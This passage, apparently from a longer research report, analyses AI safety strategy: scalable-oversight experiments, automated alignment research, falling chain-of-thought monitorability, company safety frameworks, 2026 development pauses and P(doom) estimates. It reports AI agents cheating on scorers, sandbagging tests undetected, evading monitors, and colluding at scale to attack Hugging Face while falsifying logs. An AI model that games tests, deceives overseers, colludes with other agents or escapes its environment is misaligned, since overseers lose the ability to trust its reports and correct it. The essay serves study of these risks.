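Google DeepMind bases its safety plan on the first hypothesis. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general capability will not make large jumps as long as computing power, research effort and other inputs grow gradually. They think that if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that could do all human economic work, developers would very likely have missed some major problem. With smaller steps, developers can test their methods on each new model and find out which assumptions no longer hold.

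The assumption limits the size of the steps but not how quickly they come. Ten steps over ten years would give researchers a year to study each new model, while ten in ten months would give them a month. Shah and colleagues accept that automated research could leave very little time to react, in which case they might have AI do more of the safety work.

They also limit how far ahead they plan. They design for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. In case training fails to give an AI the right goals, they would restrict its access and monitor what it does.

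Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, defends a similar view in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expects any tendency toward covert action to change gradually from one generation of AI to the next, so researchers would see it well before superintelligence. For them to miss it, he argues, generation after generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. He thinks developers would have plenty of warning if they were failing, but he does not assume they will succeed.

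One commenter's reply weakens the point about perfect hiding. An AI that cannot yet take over may barely think about doing so, so it would have almost nothing to hide. It could behave well through every test and change its mind only when it had a real chance.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Both hypotheses allow for misbehaviour in today's AI and for good test results, so neither observation is much evidence for one over the other. If methods improve step by step, their record on several generations of AI should predict how well they work on the next, and smaller failures should come before serious ones of the same kind. If deception defeats the methods, their record will at some point stop predicting how well they work.

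The two hypotheses differ most about an AI that is capable of taking over. Under the first, it should behave much like the generation before it, while under the second, it could turn on people even if it had always cooperated. Nobody can safely test this on such an AI, so researchers have to look for evidence in weaker systems.

### Weaker AI overseeing stronger AI

People alone may not be able to check the work of a much more capable AI, so many plans rely on scalable oversight, in which weaker AI that people trust helps them supervise stronger AI that they don't. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works in four games. In each game, an AI called the Houdini tries to defeat oversight and an AI called the Guard tries to stop it.

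They gave every model two chess-style Elo ratings in each game, one for playing Guard and one for playing Houdini. The ratings predict the result of a match:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

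| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among villagers who vote on whom to eliminate | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept the answer it has to defend | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful flaw in a program | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
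| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. For each game, they chose the number of links that gave the best chance of success. Because every link has to hold, ten links that each had a 99% chance of holding would give a 90% chance overall, but ten links at 90% would give only 35%.

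Success generally falls as the gap in ability widens. In Debate it levels off at around 50%, which is higher than in the other games but no better than a judge would do by guessing.

These numbers are discouraging for anyone who hopes to oversee a much stronger AI, but they are weaker evidence that deception improves faster than detection. More capable models were no better at escaping in Wargames or at winning debates. They won more often in Backdoor Code because more of their flawed programs worked, but they were no better at hiding the flaw in a working program. The low success rates therefore have a lot to do with how hard some of the games are for a Guard.

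The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and they deceived because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues estimate what happens at larger gaps by extending straight lines through the results. This method assumes that behaviour changes gradually, so it could not predict a sudden change.

They add that oversight has to succeed with every new generation. If a new generation arrived every three months and each had a 1% chance of escaping control, people would have an even chance of still being in control after about 17 years. If each had a 10% chance, that time would fall to about 20 months. Small steps are therefore safe only if each one also carries a very small risk.

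### AI as an alignment researcher

The evidence is more encouraging on whether AI can help improve the methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

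Chen and colleagues judged each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. For example, raising a model's score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. They combined three to five tests for each failure, giving a method no credit if it left any test unimproved. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

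The best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, for all ten failures. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they did better in nearly all the audits in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents tried to improve results on a single test, the gains did not carry over. This suggests that methods are more likely to generalise when researchers develop them against varied tests.

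Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while the researchers could not. The agents' score was also partly luck, since it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

None of these experiments tested superhuman systems. In the main experiments, a strong AI fixed much weaker ones, which is the reverse of the situation that worries MIRI. The failures were already known and measurable, and the methods reduced them without eliminating them. In follow-up runs on flattery, the full team of agents closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

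In a smaller experiment that came closer to the real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early Opus scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were just two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Sonnet had been trying to raise Opus's score on the same kind of audit. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor to train an AI can teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

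The agents also cheated sometimes. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. They found no cheating in the methods they reported, but they note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Much of alignment research has no score to improve, so Carlsmith's worry about telling good work from bad applies again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two possible ways around this. Developers could train AI on easier problems and hope the skill carries over, which again depends on generalisation, or split hard problems into parts that people can check, which is a form of scalable oversight. So the experiments by Chen and colleagues make it more likely that AI can help with known, measurable failures, but they provide little evidence about whether it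 can help with the problem that the second hypothesis describes.

### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Reading it is one of the few ways to catch an AI planning something its final answer would not reveal. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues put their names to a 2025 paper that described the technique as valuable but "fragile".

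In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how far a model's written reasoning contains evidence of any misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes OpenAI's tests of the model in ordinary conditions and in conditions designed to make it evade the monitors. Astra was also much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% compared with 16.1%, according to Forkast.

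When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as that model for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

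Fewer flags could mean that the model behaves better or that it is better at avoiding detection. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it respects security limits. Still, a low flag count is weaker evidence than before because monitoring has become less effective.

OpenAI also built Astra with looped Transformers, a design that repeats some of the model's internal computation before it writes anything. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

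Astra's case shows that a safety method can lose much of its value within a single generation, even when capability grows in the ordinary way. It is not evidence of a sudden jump, because the capability that made Astra harder to monitor could keep growing smoothly.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks made an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

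In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the attackers wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could cheat without losing marks, and some gave up their own chances of success to gather information for the group. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records that investigators examined contained a false account.

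Cotra had previously seen single agents cheat on single tasks. She thinks that, compared with those cases, this incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". No scale exists for measuring that distance, and she is describing the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not their ability to defeat an army. She also predicts that within about six months, AI agents will probably be able to secretly run copies of themselves inside an AI company. She thinks they could then compromise the company's monitoring and influence the models it builds next.

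The agents were trying to score well on a test, so the incident is poor evidence that they wanted power for its own sake. But it shows that cheating can lead large numbers of agents to cooperate, deceive and attack outsiders even without that motive.

### A useful warning or a closing range

The incident fits Barak's view in one respect. He expected failures to grow in size before any became catastrophic, and people discovered this one, investigated it and learned from it. OpenAI paused some training afterwards and says it has since introduced stricter isolation and fuller monitoring for its most capable models. One reader of Cotra's account asked why the tests had not run on machines without an internet connection. If simple precautions could have prevented the attack, better ones could make AI of the same ability much safer to use.

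Carlsmith's usable range may already be closing. Using AI for safety work on a large scale means running many agents at once, often with some checking others. Agents that help one another cheat would be unreliable checkers. A group of agents may also reach the upper limit of the range before any single agent would. If their written reasoning becomes less informative, it will be harder to tell how close they are to that limit.

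The incident suggests that the range is narrower than the agents' individual abilities would imply, but it does not by itself show that the range has closed. The agents were nowhere near disempowering humanity, and experiments like those of Chen and colleagues suggest that AI has become useful for at least some safety work. The fall in monitorability may be a worse sign than the incident, because people can learn from a failure only if they can see it. Cotra points out that these agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to fool human investigators, so she doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

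How much anyone can learn from an incident also depends on how it is investigated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outside researchers to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Answering them could take weeks or months, and a company could release a stronger model in the meantime.

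### Why no safe test can settle the question

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers must succeed on the first AI that could take over. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that better tests would not remove the problem. It compares such tests to checking whether a colleague named Bob would be a safe dictator by making him the pretend dictator of a small town. Bob would know that the townspeople could still stop him, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

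To test what an AI would do with real power, researchers could try to convince it that it had a real chance to take over. But this would only work on an AI that people could fool, and an AI able to take over may be too capable for that. Researchers could also study the AI's internal workings to predict what it would do. That might work, but it would rely on a theory of how AI thinks that nobody had tested on an AI with real power.

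*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* goes further than this argument allows. It claims that people should not expect their safety methods to carry over to a superintelligence, because they cannot predict what properties it will have. But being unable to predict an AI's actions does not mean being unable to predict its aims. A beginner cannot guess a grandmaster's next move but can be confident that she is trying to win. It is disputed whether people could be similarly confident about the aims of a superintelligence.

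Testing also has a statistical limit. If an AI completed 54,000 test tasks without a serious failure, researchers could be 95% confident that its rate of serious failure on such tasks was below about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, an AI that did a million tasks a day could still have more than 50 serious failures a day. The estimate would also apply only if the test tasks resembled the real ones, and no safe test includes a real opportunity to take over.

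### Results that should change people's minds

Evidence can still make one hypothesis much more likely than the other without proving it. The most persuasive evidence for step-by-step improvement would be if researchers settled on a method using one generation of AI, predicted how well it would work on the next few, and were right without adjusting the method. The result would count for more if the steps between generations were larger than the one between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and if it held for work that people find hard to check.

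Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' views. In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter wanted failure rates close to zero on existing safety tests, or a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Either would raise the commenter's opinion of current methods, though probably not enough for them to support building superintelligence. Another commenter warned that researchers who focus on lowering failure rates may mistake any reduction for progress.

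That warning is a good reason to give more weight to understanding how an AI works than to low failure rates. An AI that hides its goals could get a perfect score on a behavioural test. A method that identifies goals from the AI's internal workings would be harder to defeat, especially if it had already found goals that other researchers had secretly trained into models. If such a method kept working over several generations of AI, even a pessimist should become noticeably more hopeful.

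Other results should make people more pessimistic, such as a growing difference between how AI behaves in tests it recognises and in ordinary use, or fixes that have to be redone from scratch for each generation. Another is a fall in visible misbehaviour together with a rise in the ability to avoid detection. Astra already shows this combination, which should move people towards the second hypothesis, but only somewhat, because it evaded the monitors mainly when OpenAI pushed it to.

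The Hugging Face incident could become a test of the same kind. If OpenAI finds and corrects the cause of the agents' behaviour, and independent investigators don't find the behaviour in stronger models, the case for step-by-step improvement will be stronger. If later agents turn out to have been cooperating in the same way but hiding it better, the correction will have concealed the problem without fixing it.

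## Whether a threshold can be recognised in time and held

MIRI, Carlsmith and Bostrom would each stop AI development at a different point, but all three plans depend on someone noticing when AI is reaching that point and then keeping it there. In 2026 the leading AI companies had to do both on a small scale.

### Capability levels in company safety frameworks

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which link levels of AI capability to the precautions they promise to take. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified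 them.

OpenAI rates a model High on self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate AI research, shown either by an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

The second sign would come late. If OpenAI took four months to confirm a fivefold speed-up, it would by then have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace. The first sign could come sooner, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for not defining "superhuman research scientist". The essay adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities, but OpenAI listed no outside tests of the model's ability to improve AI.

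Anthropic sets its threshold for automated research much lower, at AI that doubles the rate of progress. It clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers questioned the wording, but the threshold is still hard to apply. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was just short of a doubling, but its range extends well to either side, so it doesn't show whether AI has doubled the pace. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a level that depended less on measuring speed. AI would reach that level if it could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

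None of these levels directly measures whether AI could take over. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a separate risk. But an AI's ability to take over also depends on the defences around it, which tests of the AI alone cannot measure.

### From High to Critical in seven months

Cybersecurity is the first area in which OpenAI has declared a model Critical. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. A High model can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful security flaws. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

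OpenAI still rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that to reach Critical, a model might have to find more serious flaws, such as those giving an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Both readings are reasonable, because OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be.

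On 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and paused any internal use of the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Twenty-five days later, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold, and it released the model two days after that. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI kept those tools for a limited group, and its safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work.

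In November OpenAI gave vetted customers access to a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown.

OpenAI recognised the threshold in time to restrict Astra's release, but too late to protect all of its development. A Critical model is supposed to have safeguards during development, yet OpenAI had to pause some of its work with Astra because the security was not good enough.

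Reaching the threshold did not stop development for long either. OpenAI uses the Critical level to decide when to add precautions, and also decides when those precautions are sufficient. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee. This may make OpenAI more careful as its models improve, but it does not keep the models below any particular level of capability.

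### How tests can miss a threshold

The tests may be too easy to show how capable a model is, as METR's time-horizon tasks already are for the strongest models. OpenAI responded to this problem in August by taking precautions because it could not rule out the Critical level. That is sensible for one model, but if the tests can't rule out Critical for any new model, they no longer help the company decide which models need the strictest precautions.

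A model may also recognise that people are testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might do so because the test is tidier than real work, for example, or offers a suspiciously easy chance to steal something. The model could then behave better than in ordinary use to seem safer, or deliberately do badly to seem less capable, which is known as sandbagging.

Suppose a company counts a model as dangerous if it can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A model that could solve 70 but deliberately failed 20 would score 50, and the company would conclude that it was safely below the threshold. This is a practical problem, because Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

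OpenAI's framework allows it to respond to sandbagging by finding a way to get the model's full effort, or by assuming the highest ability the model might be hiding. The second response is safer, but someone has to estimate how much the model is hiding. If the model's written reasoning contains little evidence of that, the estimate may be mostly guesswork.

Some abilities may appear only after testing, when people give the model better tools or run many copies together. A test of one agent could not have shown how 1,200 of them would cooperate against Hugging Face. After discovering a new ability, a company can restrict a model it runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

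Monitoring can catch some dangerous behaviour that tests miss. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring system, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was a favourable test because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. A new incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

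### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work for safety reasons in the second half of 2026. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

| Company and month | What it stopped or delayed | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Restored case by case over several weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
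| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To secure the training environment and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To check models' behaviour in smaller runs first |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | To improve security and alignment |
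| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No fixed end date | Incidents including the escape to the live internet |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed end date | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| Anthropic, November | The initial training of its next Claude model | At least six weeks, until January | To improve security and alignment |

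OpenAI used the time mainly to separate its models more securely from the internet and from one another. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the extra monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. By November OpenAI was training its leading models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

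The companies gave up a lot to make these pauses, but most of the pauses were narrow. OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold. Anthropic is delaying only the start of training for its next model, so its researchers could use the six weeks to find better algorithms and make up some of the lost time.

The six-week delay is still the closest of these cases to the planned pauses that Carlsmith and Bostrom have in mind. Anthropic said it decided on the delay independently of any security incident, according to a TechCrunch report that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's pauses were mostly responses to things that had already gone wrong or to test results that worried it.

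*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The wait would make a three-month model development cycle about 15% longer. Two weeks is enough for a quick check, but METR's staff needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

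### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made these delays after weakening its formal promise to pause. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the next capability threshold or already had the safeguards required above it. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals, risk reports and outside review.

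A serious argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a less careful one overtakes it. But every company can use this argument, and one that is only slightly ahead can always say its lead is too small. If companies pause only when they have a comfortable lead, none will pause in a close race, when they have the least time for safety work.

In 2026, the companies' actions did not closely follow their written promises. Anthropic delayed its next model even though it had dropped its pledge nine months earlier. OpenAI's framework still had a rule about halting at the Critical level, but the company released Astra two days after declaring that the model had reached that level. The release did not necessarily break the rule, because OpenAI believed it had adequate safeguards, but it shows that a promise to halt may do little to constrain a company that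 decides for itself when the condition is met.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies slow down together. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that large groups of agents could act together against people's wishes. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

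He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous AI from such weak models. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith similarly argues for saving restraint until AI is more useful.

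Amodei called his plan "pacing the frontier", a name it shares with an open letter. He set out three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety promises and examine how the company trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
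3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Of the plan's three steps, the first has progressed furthest. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also endorsed the plan but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding a model limits misuse by customers, but the company could still use it to build a stronger one.

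Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its measures could help outsiders find out what a company is doing, but they don't limit how capable its AI can become.

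The United States and China also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The channel might stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. A treaty like the one in Plan A would require much more, because each country would have to let the other inspect its data centres.

### New proposals in November

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned his plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement and control the overall pace of leading AI development. Amodei still opposes a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

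A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. They argued that even an AI with the right goals might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

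OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text that actually came next, then over n pieces:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave each correct piece a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. Perplexity changes fairly smoothly as models improve, which makes it attractive for measuring steps. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable by training it to reason better, while keeping its perplexity above a limit. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI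 has published. OpenAI has also not settled who would enforce the limits.

Unlike a fixed threshold, a speed limit doesn't require anyone to know exactly where AI becomes dangerous, because it gives researchers extra time at every level. But regulators would still have to measure progress, and METR's estimate for Anthropic shows how uncertain such measurements are. A company accused of breaking a limit of twice the earlier pace could point to the bottom of METR's range to argue that it had complied.

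Some people who want a slowdown think these proposals are too weak. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei assumes careful management and moderate caution will be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

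### From six weeks to several years

The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work for a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence that it could hold a longer pause, because a long enough pause would let competitors catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped alone. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of that lead, while Bostrom's 1.3-year pause would last more than twice as long as the lead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would also outlast it, so even his more modest plan seems to need either Chinese cooperation or export controls that slow China down considerably.

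OpenAI's August pauses also had a fairly clear end point, because its engineers could list the systems they needed to isolate, do the work and test it. A pause to solve alignment would have no comparable list of tasks, and researchers disagree about what evidence would be enough to end it. Pressure to restart would probably grow with each month without an agreed result.

No company had to prove to a rival that it had stopped. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing when it did not know whether other companies followed similar standards. Embedded evaluators could give rival American companies some assurance that a competitor had stopped, but they could not find a secret project in another country.

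It would be more useful for OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the same kind of training for the same three months, with evaluators inside each company reporting to both. That would test whether competitors can agree on what counts as stopping, detect violations and resist restarting early. But the trial would not include China, and three months would be too short to show whether governments could keep such an agreement after an election or a serious dispute.

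## Whether later arrival improves the odds of survival

Supporters of a slowdown, including Amodei, believe people are more likely to survive if the most capable AI arrives later, but very few have estimated how much more likely. Any estimate depends on how its author breaks the problem into parts, so it helps to start with a simple way of turning opinions about AI into a probability of survival.

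### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive, which they call survival stories:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes that powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
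- **Oversight:** some powerful AI has goals that would lead it to destroy humanity, but people reliably find it and shut it down.

They see a serious difficulty with each story. Companies are putting huge amounts of money and talent into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need every country to agree, though each could gain by continuing to develop AI. An AI's goals may conflict with ours because resources are limited and because people plan to control it. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but people can make it only so reliable.

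Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if everyone dies, if the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count cases where an AI takes political control but leaves people free in their private lives, so their P(doom) leaves out some AI takeovers.

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail, so:

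P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier stories have already failed. The table shows how the total changes for five imaginary people.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau succeeds | Ban succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
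| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Moderate disagreements about each story become large disagreements about the total. The pessimist thinks each story is 1.8 times as likely to fail as the moderate optimist does, and ends up with a P(doom) more than ten times as high. Someone who gave each story between a 5% and a 25% chance of success would have a P(doom) anywhere from 32% to 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give the lower figure as 24%, apparently by mistake.)

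Each probability depends on the earlier failures. Suppose someone thinks oversight has a 50% chance of working in general. If alignment has already failed, they might give it only 20%, because an AI that fooled the alignment researchers may also be good at fooling its overseers. With the other three stories at 50%, that change raises P(doom) from 6% to 10%.

P(doom) also depends on how many survival stories the list includes. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve it, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be more stories. Their best argument for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on exact numbers. To keep P(doom) below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working.

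None of these probabilities is tied to a date. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, so a ten-year halt would not count as a cultural plateau unless it led to a lasting ban. The halt would have to help mostly by improving alignment and oversight. For the moderate optimist, the risk once very powerful AI exists is 50% × 50%, or 25%. If the extra ten years raised the chances of success for alignment and oversight to 60% each, the risk would fall to 40% × 40%, or 16%.

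More time also allows for more accidents, which could persuade governments to impose a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI that could destroy a small city in 2030. Safety technology stops it, so nobody acts, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety researchers should also work to ensure that accidents and near-accidents lead to bans. The Hugging Face attack suggests this is difficult, since it led OpenAI to pause some training but did not lead to any government bans.

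### A forecast of risk by date

In a 2022 forecast on the forum LessWrong, Eli Lifland (posting as elifland) estimated the probability of AGI arriving in each of five periods and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. The last column of the table replaces his arrival probabilities with invented ones for someone who expects AGI much sooner.

| Arrival of AGI | Risk given arrival | Lifland's probability of arrival, 2022 | Probability with earlier arrival |
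|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
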